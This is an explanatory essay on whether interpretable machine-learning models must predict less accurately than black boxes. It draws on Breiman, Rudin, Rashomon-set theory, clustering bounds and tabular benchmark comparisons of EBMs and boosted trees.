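# Does explainability cost predictive performance, and can the two be reconciled?

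## What does it mean to say that explainability costs accuracy?

Explainability is people's ability to learn why a computer model gave a particular output. The models discussed here use machine learning, in which a computer works out from past cases how to predict new ones, such as whether a borrower will default or which word is likely to come next in a sentence. Many researchers believe that a model people can understand must predict less accurately than one they can't. This belief is usually called the accuracy–interpretability trade-off or the performance–explainability trade-off. The belief matters most where people, such as judges and lenders, have to answer for individual decisions.

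### Measuring how well a model predicts

Modelers fit a model to one set of cases, the training set, and then try it on a test set that wasn't used in the fitting. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, describes an example from the 1970s. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to tell whether a compound contained chlorine from its mass spectrum, a record of the weights of its fragments. Leo Breiman, a statistician then working as a consultant, had 30,000 compounds with known structures. He fitted his models to 25,000 of them, drawn at random, and kept the other 5,000 for testing. His final model was right for 95% of the compounds with chlorine and 95% of those without.

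Holding some cases out of training guards against overfitting. A flexible enough model can reproduce its training cases almost perfectly, including chance patterns, and then predict new cases badly. When data are scarce, analysts hold out a tenth of the cases, fit the model to the rest, repeat this many times with a different tenth, and average the errors.

Accuracy is the share of test cases that the model gets right. A useless model can still have high accuracy. For example, if 2% of borrowers default, a model that predicts "no default" for everybody is 98% accurate. Researchers therefore often report the AUC (area under the curve) instead, which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

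For example, a model might score two positive test cases 0.9 and 0.4, and three negative ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. That makes six pairs of one positive and one negative. The positive at 0.9 ranks above all three negatives, while the positive at 0.4 ranks above 0.3 and 0.1 but below 0.6. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Accuracy on the same five cases depends on the threshold. If every score above 0.5 counts as a positive prediction, the model is right in three of the five cases (60%). With a threshold of 0.35, it is right in four (80%). The AUC is 0.83 either way because it depends only on how the scores are ordered. "Predictive performance" can mean any such measure, so a claim that one model performs two points worse than another means little unless we know which measure was used.

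### Models that people can read

A model is interpretable if a person can follow its computation. Most interpretable models used on tabular data belong to one of four families. Tabular data is arranged in rows and columns, where each column is meaningful on its own, such as age or income.

The simplest to show is a rule list. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints one that predicts whether a person will face arrest again within two years. In paraphrase, it runs:

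1. For a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, for anyone with more than three earlier offences, predict arrest.
4. For everybody else, predict no arrest.

A 22-year-old with two earlier offences falls under the second line, and anybody can check that. The list looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm named CORELS found it in records from Broward County, Florida. CORELS searches for the list that minimises

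share of training cases wrong + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of an extra rule. At λ = 0.01, a rule earns its place only if it cuts the training error by at least one percentage point.

A decision tree is a branching series of questions. A case's answers determine which end point it reaches, and that end point gives the prediction. In the late 1970s Breiman built a large tree to find out why criminal cases in Colorado took so long, and explained it to the state's judges. One branch separated out District N, where delays were longer. On the way out he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet."

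Points scores add up small whole numbers. For example, a score for rearrest might add a point for being under 25 and a point for having more than three earlier arrests, and subtract one for five years without an arrest. A higher total means a higher risk. People have made such scores by hand since at least 1928, when the criminologist Ernest Burgess published one for parole, and doctors use hundreds of them. Algorithms can now choose the items and the points from data. Rudin describes one called RiskSLIM, which picks whole numbers between −10 and 10, with a penalty for each item it keeps. Its score for rearrest within three years has five items, each worth one point up or down.

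The generalized additive model, or GAM, is easiest to understand as a loosened linear model. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of the field, write the linear model as

y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ,

where each input x has one fixed weight k. That forces every effect to be a straight line. A straight line suits age badly in a model of reoffending, as Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out, because the predicted risk ought to fall as people get older and then level off. A GAM replaces each weight with a curve:

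F(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Here β₀ is a baseline and each f is a curve that the computer fits to the data and a person can view on a graph. Suppose a lender's GAM has a baseline of −2, and for one applicant the debt curve adds 1.2 and the income curve subtracts 0.5, for a total of −1.3. A fixed S-shaped function converts that total into a default probability of about 21%, and the lender can see that the applicant's debts raised the probability.

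### Models that people cannot read

Much of the extra accuracy that people attribute to complex models on tabular data comes from combining trees. A random forest grows many trees (50 or 100 in Breiman's description), each with some randomness, and predicts whatever most of them predict. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and sums their predictions. A person can read any one of these trees but not several hundred at once. Boosting can also produce a readable model, however. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a modern GAM that uses boosted trees to fit its curves and a few joint effects of two inputs, all of which can be shown as graphs.

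Neural networks consist of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, applies a fixed non-linear function and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights. The large language models behind today's chatbots have billions of weights, and what a model learns from its data is spread across many of them, so inspecting them one at a time reveals little.

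Random forests and neural networks are the standard examples of a black box, a model whose workings outsiders can't follow. Rudin says a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is secret, but Rudin judges from its documentation that people could understand it if its owner published it.

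A model can also belong to a readable family and still not be explainable. In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) observe that a decision tree may stop being explainable if it grows without limit. Similarly, a rule list of three lines is interpretable but one of three thousand is not, even though they are the same type of model.

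### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

Another way to get an explanation is to leave the black box as it is and use a separate method to explain its output afterwards, which is called post-hoc explanation. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known methods. LIME fits a small linear model to the black box's behaviour around a single case. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs using a rule from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of sharing a joint gain. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's output.

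An interpretable model's computation is its own explanation, whereas a post-hoc method produces a separate explanation that may not match what the black box computes. Fidelity is how closely the two match. Rudin argues against post-hoc explanation largely on the grounds that fidelity can never be perfect.

Mumuni and Mumuni use "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably, as much of the field does, whereas Rudin distinguishes sharply between them. A paper that reports an accurate "explainable" model may therefore mean a generalized additive model (GAM) or a neural network with SHAP explanations added, and these are quite different evidence on whether making a model understandable reduces its accuracy.

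### Where the belief came from

Breiman gave the classic statement of this belief in 2001. He wrote that in prediction, "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict", and he called this conflict the Occam dilemma, after the maxim that simpler is better. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He based the grades on a comparison on ten data sets, six of which appear here.

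| Data set | Test error, single tree (%) | Test error, random forest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Glass types | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Printed letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Satellite images | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |

The forest is more accurate every time, by margins ranging from about one percentage point on diabetes to eleven on handwritten digits. The trees all came from CART, a 1984 program that Breiman had helped write. CART chooses its questions one at a time and never searches for the best tree overall. Rudin replied in 2025 that Breiman had mistaken CART's limits for those of trees in general. On her account, a small, accurate tree may have existed that CART could not find, and current software finds such trees in seconds or minutes.

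Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the firm Fair, Isaac, disagreed in a comment on Breiman's paper. He reported that his additive scorecard had slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data. Breiman answered that this was an exception, but Rudin now calls it the norm.

Fifteen years later, the belief had become a premise of public research funding. In August 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) invited bids for a four-year programme on explainable AI. In its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), DARPA recounted that early AI systems reasoned with symbols and could print out their steps, but were expensive and brittle. Machine learning succeeded, but its systems were opaque. DARPA therefore saw "an inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, with deep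 learning (neural networks of many layers) at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end.

The next day Gunning, the programme's manager, presented this as a chart for prospective bidders. His slide in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) plotted prediction accuracy against explainability and placed the techniques of the day between the two axes, with the label "notional" beside explainability. It was meant to show what the programme would fund, which was new techniques that would be more explainable and still perform well. Gunning and Aha published the chart again in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) and called it a "notional graph".

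Rudin criticized the chart because nobody had plotted it from data and neither axis had units. It seemed to show several algorithms run on one data set, but it was unclear which ones, and she doubted that comparing a decision-tree program from 1984 with deep learning from 2018 would be a fair test. She also objected to the idea of a fixed data set. On a real project, analysts use the results to find faults in the data, fix them and start again, and a readable model helps them do it. Her example was a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data, but the corrections that readable models made possible improved the predictions significantly.

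DARPA labeled the chart "notional" and never presented it as a measurement, so her criticism applies more strongly to those who later treated it as one. Similar charts still appear. Mumuni and Mumuni drew one in 2025. They noted that the chart assumes a complex problem, and that simple models are competitive on simpler ones.

Rudin, who made the word "myth" famous in this debate, applies it only to the claim that a trade-off *necessarily* exists. Her evidence comes mostly from structured data with meaningful columns, where she finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well once analysts have prepared the data. She also argues on theoretical grounds that when data allow many good models, at least one of them is probably simple. By 2025 she had tied her thesis to problems in which the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, and she accepted that neural networks dominate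 in vision and language.

### Four claims under one name

These authors all write about "the trade-off", but the term covers at least four claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

The claim that explainability costs accuracy is usually about the choice of model, for example that a bank limited to models its staff can read will predict less accurately than it could if it allowed any model. The loss in accuracy is the performance of the best available model minus that of the best interpretable one on the same test cases. If their AUCs are 0.80 and 0.79, the loss is 0.01. Crook and colleagues claim that for some real-world tasks, raising a model's performance necessarily lowers its explainability, and vice versa. Finding one task without this conflict does not refute them, because their claim covers only some tasks. Nor does a weak tree losing to a strong network prove that the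 conflict is unavoidable, since a better tree might exist.

People also say that adding explanations to a finished model makes it less accurate. If the explanation method only feeds cases to the model and looks at the outputs, the predictions don't change. However, Mumuni and Mumuni mention some methods that interfere with the black box and degrade its predictions. They also mention that building the explanation in during training can reduce accuracy, but this restricts the kind of model used, so it belongs with the claim about choosing a model.

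Explainability also takes time and skill. Crook and colleagues propose adding time to the trade-off, since a team on a fixed schedule has to choose between performance and explainability but may improve both with a longer one. Rudin agrees that interpretable models can take considerable effort. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a points score by hand, adding and dropping variables, a task RiskSLIM later helped with. She thinks the effort is worthwhile when decisions are serious. Crook and colleagues reply that a fair comparison would give the same time and expertise to a team working out how a black box works.

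The remaining claim is that explanations make the people who use the model perform worse at their own task. For instance, a doctor might accept a wrong diagnosis because it came with a plausible reason. In its call, DARPA provided for measuring the model's accuracy separately from the explanations' effect on users, and recognised that explanations might contribute to users' performance "positively or negatively".

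The four can differ in a single case. A hospital might find that a points score is as accurate as its neural network on test data, but that the score took a year longer to build and that doctors who see the points decide no better than before.

People who argue about the trade-off take roughly four positions. Breiman argues that we should first find the model that predicts best, then try to understand why it does. Rudin holds that for high-stakes decisions on tabular data the trade-off is a myth and black boxes are generally unnecessary. Crook and colleagues think the trade-off depends on the case, particularly on the time and expertise available, the patterns in the data and the risks of error. Others would say that the real issue is whether those who answer for a decision can inspect the model behind it, correct it and stop using it. Rudin comes near this view when she objects that companies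 profit from black boxes without necessarily being responsible for the quality of individual predictions.

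## Is there a mathematical reason for a cost?

Interpretable models are a subset of all models, so the most accurate interpretable model can't be more accurate than the most accurate model overall. This seems to prove that interpretability must reduce accuracy.

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, put this formally without having to define interpretability. They let H be all the models that an analyst might consider, and H_I the ones that somebody has judged interpretable for the task at hand. The true error R(h) is the probability that model h misclassifies a new case. Then

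lowest R(h) in H ≤ lowest R(h) in H_I.

The inequality is true, but its two sides can be equal, in which case requiring interpretability does not reduce accuracy. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) accordingly describes the trade-off as arising only when no accurate model is interpretable.

The inequality also compares the best model in each class, and an analyst with limited data rarely finds either. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore split a trained model's error in two. The approximation error is the error of the best model in the class. The estimation error is whatever the analyst adds by choosing a model from a finite sample, mostly through overfitting. Restricting the class can only raise the approximation error, but it often lowers the estimation error. Up to a constant, the estimation error is at most

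√((d + log(1/δ)) / m),

where m is the number of training cases and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The quantity d, called the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of cases that models in the class can label in every possible way.

Suppose the best model in a large class is wrong 10% of the time and the best interpretable model is wrong 12% of the time. With a few hundred training cases, estimation error might add six points to the first figure and two to the second, so the interpretable model would have the lower error rate, 14% against 16%. With a million cases, both estimation errors nearly vanish, and the model from the larger class is more accurate by about two points. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that almost any relation between accuracy and interpretability can arise in this way.

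### An example with two inputs

In one example, two inputs are each 0 or 1, and their four combinations are equally common. The outcome is 1 when exactly one input is 1. A two-level decision tree checks one input and then the other, and it always predicts the outcome correctly.

An additive model computes a score, F = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), and predicts 1 whenever F is above some threshold. It is right every time only if F(0,1) and F(1,0) are above the threshold and F(0,0) and F(1,1) are at or below it. But F(0,1) + F(1,0) always equals F(0,0) + F(1,1), because both sums contain the same terms, so no choice of curves meets both conditions. The model can get at most three of the four combinations right, for example by predicting 1 whenever at least one input is 1, which gives an accuracy of 75%.

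If we next flip a random share p of the outcomes, a model's accuracy changes from a to p + a(1 − 2p).

| Outcomes flipped | Two-level tree | Best additive score | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 75% | 25 |
| 10% | 90% | 70% | 20 |
| 30% | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

An interpretable model loses no accuracy here if a tree is acceptable, but it loses up to 25 percentage points if it has to be purely additive. An explainable boosting machine that includes the joint effect of the two inputs would match the tree. Noise multiplies the gap by 1 − 2p, so the gap disappears only when the outcome is a coin toss.

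Approximating a real pattern may require a very deep decision tree. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) study when a tree built from simple questions can approximate a fixed yes/no pattern. For any pattern and any set of questions, exactly one of three things is true: trees cannot get arbitrarily close to the pattern; they can, but there is no general limit on the depth that a given accuracy requires; or some fixed depth is enough for any accuracy and any mix of cases. Even in the third case, the tree may be hard to interpret, because the fixed depth could be large and a tree with 20 levels can have over a million end points.

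### When many models are good

Breiman noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) used this effect to argue that simple, accurate models often exist.

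Let F be a class of models, L̂(f) the average loss of model f on the training data (such as the share of cases it gets wrong), and f̂ the model with the lowest loss. The Rashomon set is

{ f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ },

where θ is a margin that the analyst chooses. If the best model is wrong on 20% of cases and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model that is wrong on at most 21%. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of F. If F has a million models and 5,000 are in the set, the ratio is 0.5%. For infinite classes, volume replaces the count. A more recent definition, in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), adds a penalty for complexity to the loss and typically sets the margin at a 1–3% drop in accuracy.

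The argument makes two assumptions about a complex class of models and a simpler class inside it. First, every good complex model has a simple model within a distance δ, where distance measures how much two models' outputs differ. Second, the loss is smooth, so a small change in a model changes its loss only slightly. If we pack the Rashomon set with as many balls of radius δ as will fit, with their centres at least 2δ apart, each ball contains a simple model. The set therefore contains at least as many simple models as balls, and a larger set has room for more balls.

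In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) defend the closeness assumption for trees by noting that any set of boosted trees is equivalent to one deeper tree, and that shallow trees can approximate deep ones.

But the result depends mostly on that assumption. If it holds, even the best complex model has a simple neighbour with nearly the same loss, no matter how few other good models there are. The assumption fails in the two-input example, where no additive score is close to the tree. It can also guarantee little when there are many inputs. One result that Semenova and colleagues cite approximates a smooth function of d inputs by N flat pieces, with an error that shrinks like N^(−1/d). With 20 inputs, halving that error takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as many pieces, which is far too many for anyone to read. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge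 that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

Another of their theorems assumes only that at least one simple model has a true error within γ of the lowest in the complex class. The best simple model's training error is then probably close to that lowest true error. With 10,000 training cases, a million simple models and 95% confidence, the training error is at most 3.0 percentage points below the lowest true error and at most γ plus 1.2 points above it. Nobody can check whether such a simple model exists, because true errors are unknown.

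They also looked for the effect in 38 real classification data sets from the University of California, Irvine's public repository. They ran five algorithms on each, ranging from logistic regression, which is linear, to random forests and boosted trees. They estimated each Rashomon ratio by sampling 250,000 seven-level trees for each split of the data, with θ set to five percentage points. Wherever the ratio was large, the five algorithms performed within about five points of one another, and their test accuracy was close to their training accuracy. The converse did not hold, since all five also did well on some data sets where the ratio was small.

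They added 14 regression data sets, for a total of 52, and measured how the ratio changes as the class grows, for instance as trees go from one level to seven. At first, the lowest training error falls while the ratio stays about the same or rises. Then the error levels off and the ratio drops. All 52 data sets followed this pattern in full or in part. They advise running several standard algorithms first. If very different algorithms perform similarly, searching for an interpretable model is probably worthwhile.

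This is useful evidence, but five points is a wide margin, and a two-point difference might matter a great deal to a lender. Even the "large" ratios were tiny, around 10⁻³⁷%, compared with 10⁻⁴⁰% or less for the small ones. This matters for a further theorem, which assumes that the simple class is a random draw from the complex one. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a random draw of 526 gives the guarantee with 99% probability. At a ratio of 10⁻³⁷%, the draw would need about 10³⁹ models to contain even one good model on average. Interpretable models aren't a random draw, so this doesn't refute the argument, but we can't determine from the ratio alone whether an interpretable model is among the good ones.

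### Why noise favours simpler models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noise in the outcomes can produce large Rashomon sets. For example, whether a released prisoner commits another crime depends partly on things that no data set records, such as whether the person finds a job. They describe four steps that lead from this kind of noise to simple models.

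1. Noise makes the loss more variable. A model that is wrong with probability e has a loss with variance e(1 − e). If it is wrong 10% of the time, the variance is 0.09. Flip 20% of the outcomes and it is wrong 26% of the time, with a variance of 0.19.
2. A more variable loss makes training error a worse guide to true error. Their bound on the difference between the two contains a term proportional to √(σ²/n), where σ² is the largest variance among the good models and n is the number of cases.
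3. The analyst notices the overfitting on held-out cases and switches to a simpler class. When they added noise to four real data sets, cross-validation picked shallower trees.
4. The simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio, because making a class more complex adds bad models faster than good ones. With a larger share of good models to choose from, the analyst may find one that is simpler still.

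They proved the last step for decision trees under two assumptions. Every end point of a good tree must classify clearly more cases correctly than incorrectly, and the data must include enough inputs that are useless by themselves. They also computed the ratios for 19 data sets, and the ratios fell as the models became more complex. In a separate test on 12 data sets, they flipped up to 25% of the outcomes and counted the good trees with up to four levels. On average, the number of good trees rose with the noise. They concede that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets has mostly experimental support.

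The first three steps are the earlier trade-off between approximation and estimation error, with noise raising the estimation error. They depend on limited data, so an analyst who later collects a hundred times as many cases might do better by going back to the complex class. The shrinking gap in the two-input example is a separate effect, which would remain with unlimited data.

### Rudin's reply to Breiman

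In 2025, Rudin used these results to answer Breiman, who had claimed both that data usually allow many good models and that accurate models have to be complex. She replied that the two claims are generally incompatible, and that the Rashomon effect "nullifies the Occam Dilemma", Breiman's name for the conflict between accuracy and simplicity. To illustrate, she considered a polynomial of degree p and all the functions within some distance of it. Some of these functions are smoother than the original, and if the distance is large enough, some are polynomials of lower degree.

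She thinks Breiman saw a conflict because he counted only linear models and CART trees as simple. She counts any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, including GAMs and optimized trees. The two-input example supports her. An analyst who tried only additive scores would conclude that accuracy requires complexity, even though a tree with two questions is accurate.

Her reply requires both enough noise and simpler models that can represent the complex ones well. Even with 30% of outcomes flipped, the additive score still trails the tree by ten points because it can't represent the pattern. "Nullifies" is therefore too strong for any one kind of interpretable model. It is more plausible for all of them together, since one kind may be able to represent a pattern that another can't.

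Rudin accepts that the effect may be weaker when the inputs determine the outcome, as with images and language. Dziugaite and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. Estimation error normally shrinks like √(C/m), where m is the number of training cases and C is the capacity of the class, a measure of flexibility such as the VC dimension. If some model in the class makes almost no errors, estimation error can shrink much faster, like C/m. For example, with 10,000 training cases, a complex class with a capacity of 100 that can get close to zero error has an estimation error on the order of 0.01, while a simple class with a capacity of 25 that can't get close to zero has one on the order of 0.05. The simple class then loses its usual advantage with limited data, and it also has the higher approximation error.

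Explainability need not reduce predictive performance on a noiseless problem, though. The two-input problem has no noise in its original form, and a small tree solves it perfectly. The noise argument gives a reason to expect that a simple model will perform well before anyone has looked for one, but that reason is mostly missing for low-noise problems.

### Finding the simple model

Proving that a good simple model exists doesn't produce it. Analysts usually look for one by minimising training error plus λ times the model's size, as CORELS does for rule lists. For trees, the size could be the number of leaves.

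Finding a good points score is hard because there are so many candidates. A score with 20 possible items, each worth a whole number from −10 to 10, has 21²⁰ versions, or about 3 × 10²⁶. Neural networks are easier to train in this respect because their weights can take any value, so a computer can improve them in small steps. That isn't possible with whole numbers or yes/no rules. According to Rudin, fitting an ordinary linear model and rounding its weights tends to give inaccurate scores, and methods that add conditions one at a time may end up with 200 where five would do.

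Finding an accurate interpretable rule can be provably hard, even when one exists. Dziugaite and colleagues borrow an example from learning theory in which the rule has the form "(A and B) or (C and D) or (E and F)": three groups of conditions, of which at least one must hold in full. Even if some rule of this form fits the data perfectly, no algorithm can reliably learn a good rule in that form in a reasonable (polynomial) time unless RP = NP, which few computer scientists believe. The problem becomes easy if the answer may take another form. Any rule of the original form is equivalent to a long list of requirements, each of which is met when at least one of three conditions holds. With n yes/no inputs there are (2n)³ possible requirements, and an algorithm can quickly find which ones to keep. With 20 inputs that is 64,000 candidates, and the resulting list may be too long for anyone to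 follow. Insisting on the readable form therefore increases computing time, and an analyst who runs out of time will settle for a less accurate rule.

These results concern the worst case, and real data are often easier to handle. CORELS found the best rule list for the Broward County records in under a minute, because proven theorems let it skip most of the search. Rudin and colleagues report a decision tree with seven end points, which an algorithm found in 8.1 seconds using credit records from FICO, the US credit-scoring company. The tree's test accuracy was about 72%, the same as that of boosted trees and an eight-layer neural network.

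Other algorithms list the whole Rashomon set instead of returning one model. TreeFARMS, for example, finds every small tree whose error plus size penalty is close to the minimum. An analyst can then pick the tree that makes most sense to experts in the field. Finding all these trees takes much longer than finding one, and researchers are still trying to speed it up, most recently in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026).

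### A proved cost in clustering

Mathematicians have worked out almost exactly how much requiring interpretability can worsen the result of clustering. Clustering sorts data points into k groups of similar points, with no outcome to predict. Each group has a centre, and a good clustering keeps points close to their centres. The k-medians cost is the sum of the points' distances from their centres, and the k-means cost is the sum of the squared distances.

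The best clusters can have boundaries that combine many features and are hard to describe. Dasgupta and colleagues, in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (2020), therefore studied clusters defined by a small tree. Each question in the tree compares one feature with a threshold, such as "is age above 40?", and each of the k end points is a cluster. They defined the price of explainability as the cost of the best such clustering divided by the cost of the best clustering of any kind, on the worst possible data set. They constructed data on which this ratio grows at least in proportion to log k.

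Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, nearly settled the question for k-medians. The price is at most

1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1)),

which is 2 for two clusters, about 3.1 for five and about 6.2 for a hundred. They also constructed data on which no threshold tree can do much better than ln k, the natural logarithm of k. Since the upper bound grows at the same rate as ln k, there is little left to improve when k is large.

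The upper bound comes from a simple algorithm. It starts from a good ordinary clustering and makes random cuts, each of which must separate at least two of the remaining centres, until every centre has its own region. To see where the sum comes from, take a point that is 1 unit from its own centre, while the other k − 1 centres are a large distance D away, each along a different feature. A cut separates the point from a centre with a probability proportional to that centre's distance. When j distant centres remain, the next cut has about a 1/(jD) chance of separating the point from its own centre, which would leave it about D from its new one. This stage therefore adds about 1/(jD) × D = 1/j to the point's expected distance. Adding up the stages gives the sum in brackets, and the 1 in front of it is the original distance. The hard part was proving that no other arrangement of centres is worse.

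For k-means, the price of explainability is much higher, growing at least in proportion to k and at most in proportion to k ln ln k. These rates are close, since ln ln k is only about 1.9 when k is 1,000. *SpEx* (2025) still gives these as the best known bounds for both problems.

Finding the best tree is also hard. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a tree whose cost is within a factor of about ½ ln k of the best tree's. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes an AI research agent that proved a deterministic algorithm can achieve the k-medians bound when either the number of clusters or the number of features is fixed.

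Unlike the restricted-class inequality, these results prove that the cost is sometimes greater than zero and show how large it can get. But they describe data sets that mathematicians built as worst cases, and Gupta and colleagues note that practical data often have good explainable clusterings. The price also measures how tightly the clusters fit the existing data, not how well a model predicts new cases. And it depends on the form of the explanation, as the cost did in the two-input example. According to *SpEx*, more expressive trees can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, without increasing the k-means cost, although they are arguably harder to understand.

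## How large is the cost on tabular data?

Mathematically, the loss in predictive performance from using an interpretable model can be anything from zero to very large, so researchers have measured it by testing interpretable models and black boxes on the same data. On typical yes/no problems, the best interpretable models usually come within about 0.01 AUC of boosted trees. The gap is larger on some numerical predictions, and the gap to the best black boxes has grown since 2025 because pretrained neural networks have overtaken boosted trees.

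### What a difference of 0.01 means

Out of every 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, a model with an AUC of 0.80 ranks 10 more correctly than a model with an AUC of 0.79. The number of decisions this changes depends on the threshold.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 will default, and rejects the 100 with the highest risk scores. There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, so a gain of 0.01 in AUC means 900 more pairs in the right order. A new model could achieve this by moving one defaulter from the bottom of the ranking to the top, past all 900 repayers. That changes two decisions, because the lender now rejects the defaulter and accepts whoever drops out of the riskiest 100. The model could instead swap 30 repayers just above the cut-off with 30 defaulters just below it. This also corrects 30 × 30 = 900 pairs, but it changes 60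 decisions. The same swap far below the cut-off changes no decisions.

A small gap may also be due to chance. The documentation for NodeGAM, a GAM that uses neural networks, compares several models at their default settings. In predicting deaths in intensive care from 25,000 records, the boosted-tree program XGBoost has an AUC of 0.845 and an explainable boosting machine (EBM) has 0.842, each plus or minus about 0.019. On census data about income, both models have an AUC of 0.927.

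### Comparisons across many data sets

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets. They tuned each model extensively, using 68,500 runs in total, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off on tabular data. This means that people don't always have to give up accuracy to get a readable model, though they might still lose a little on average. Most of the same researchers had reached that conclusion in an earlier study of five GAMs, six other models and 12 data sets, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarizes.

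In 2022 Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou measured what they called the cost of comprehensibility on nearly 100 classification data sets. They compared readable models (small sets of rules, small trees and simple linear models) with black boxes that included random forests and neural networks. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, a readable model could replace the black box without sacrificing accuracy on almost 70% of the data sets. The article doesn't define how small a difference counts as no sacrifice, and a tolerance of one percentage point would give a higher share than a tolerance of zero. It also doesn't give the size of the loss on the other data sets.

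*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) covers far more data. It reviews 143 papers that applied both kinds of model to real tabular data, 430 data sets in all. Neither kind was consistently better. Neural networks tended to perform better on larger data sets and on those with more inputs, although this advantage narrowed over time. This fits the earlier argument that a flexible model needs many cases to benefit from its flexibility.

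The largest recent study of interpretable models, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), compares them only with one another. It tested 16 methods on 216 real data sets, nine on 137 regression problems, where the model predicts a number, and seven on 79 yes/no classification problems. In regression, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were clearly ahead. In classification, no method was consistently best, and a data set's measurable features didn't help predict which method would do best.

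Billa and colleagues included no boosted trees or large neural networks, so we can't use their results to measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring interpretability. The results do show that the choice of interpretable model matters. A researcher who compares a black box with only one interpretable model may measure the weakness of that model instead of that loss.

Billa and colleagues also report an "interpretability tax" in computing time. Methods that search for very small models, such as optimal trees, took significantly longer to train than standard interpretable methods, which is consistent with the hardness results for finding simple rules. But not all readable models take longer to train, as the next comparison shows.

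### EBMs against boosted trees

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, a benchmark whose maintainers keep updating it with new models. They examined 1,053 data sets from earlier studies and kept 51, excluding duplicates, tables derived from images or text, data generated from a formula, and sets with fewer than 500 training cases. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record performance, counts 30 yes/no problems, eight problems with more than two classes and 13 regression problems among the 51.

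Most models were tested with their default settings and up to 200 random alternatives, and the best result for each usually came from averaging predictions across several settings. The comparison was fair to EBMs. Their developers supplied the range of settings, and a few EBM runs exceeded the one-hour limit applied to the other models. Tuning an EBM took about 1,330 seconds per 1,000 cases, compared with 420 for LightGBM and 1,660 for CatBoost, both boosted-tree programs, and 6,560 for RealMLP, the neural network that ranked first.

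These are the AUCs for nine of the yes/no problems, after tuning and averaging. The last column gives the best of XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost.

| Data set | Linear model | EBM | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline satisfaction | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.995 |
| Android malware | 0.981 | 0.985 | 0.986 |
| Bank marketing | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.766 |
| Blood donation | 0.755 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| Credit card default | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 |
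| Credit risk (1,000 loans) | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 |
| Customer churn | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.922 |
| Insurance policies | 0.736 | 0.761 | 0.761 |
| Marketing campaign | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.911 |

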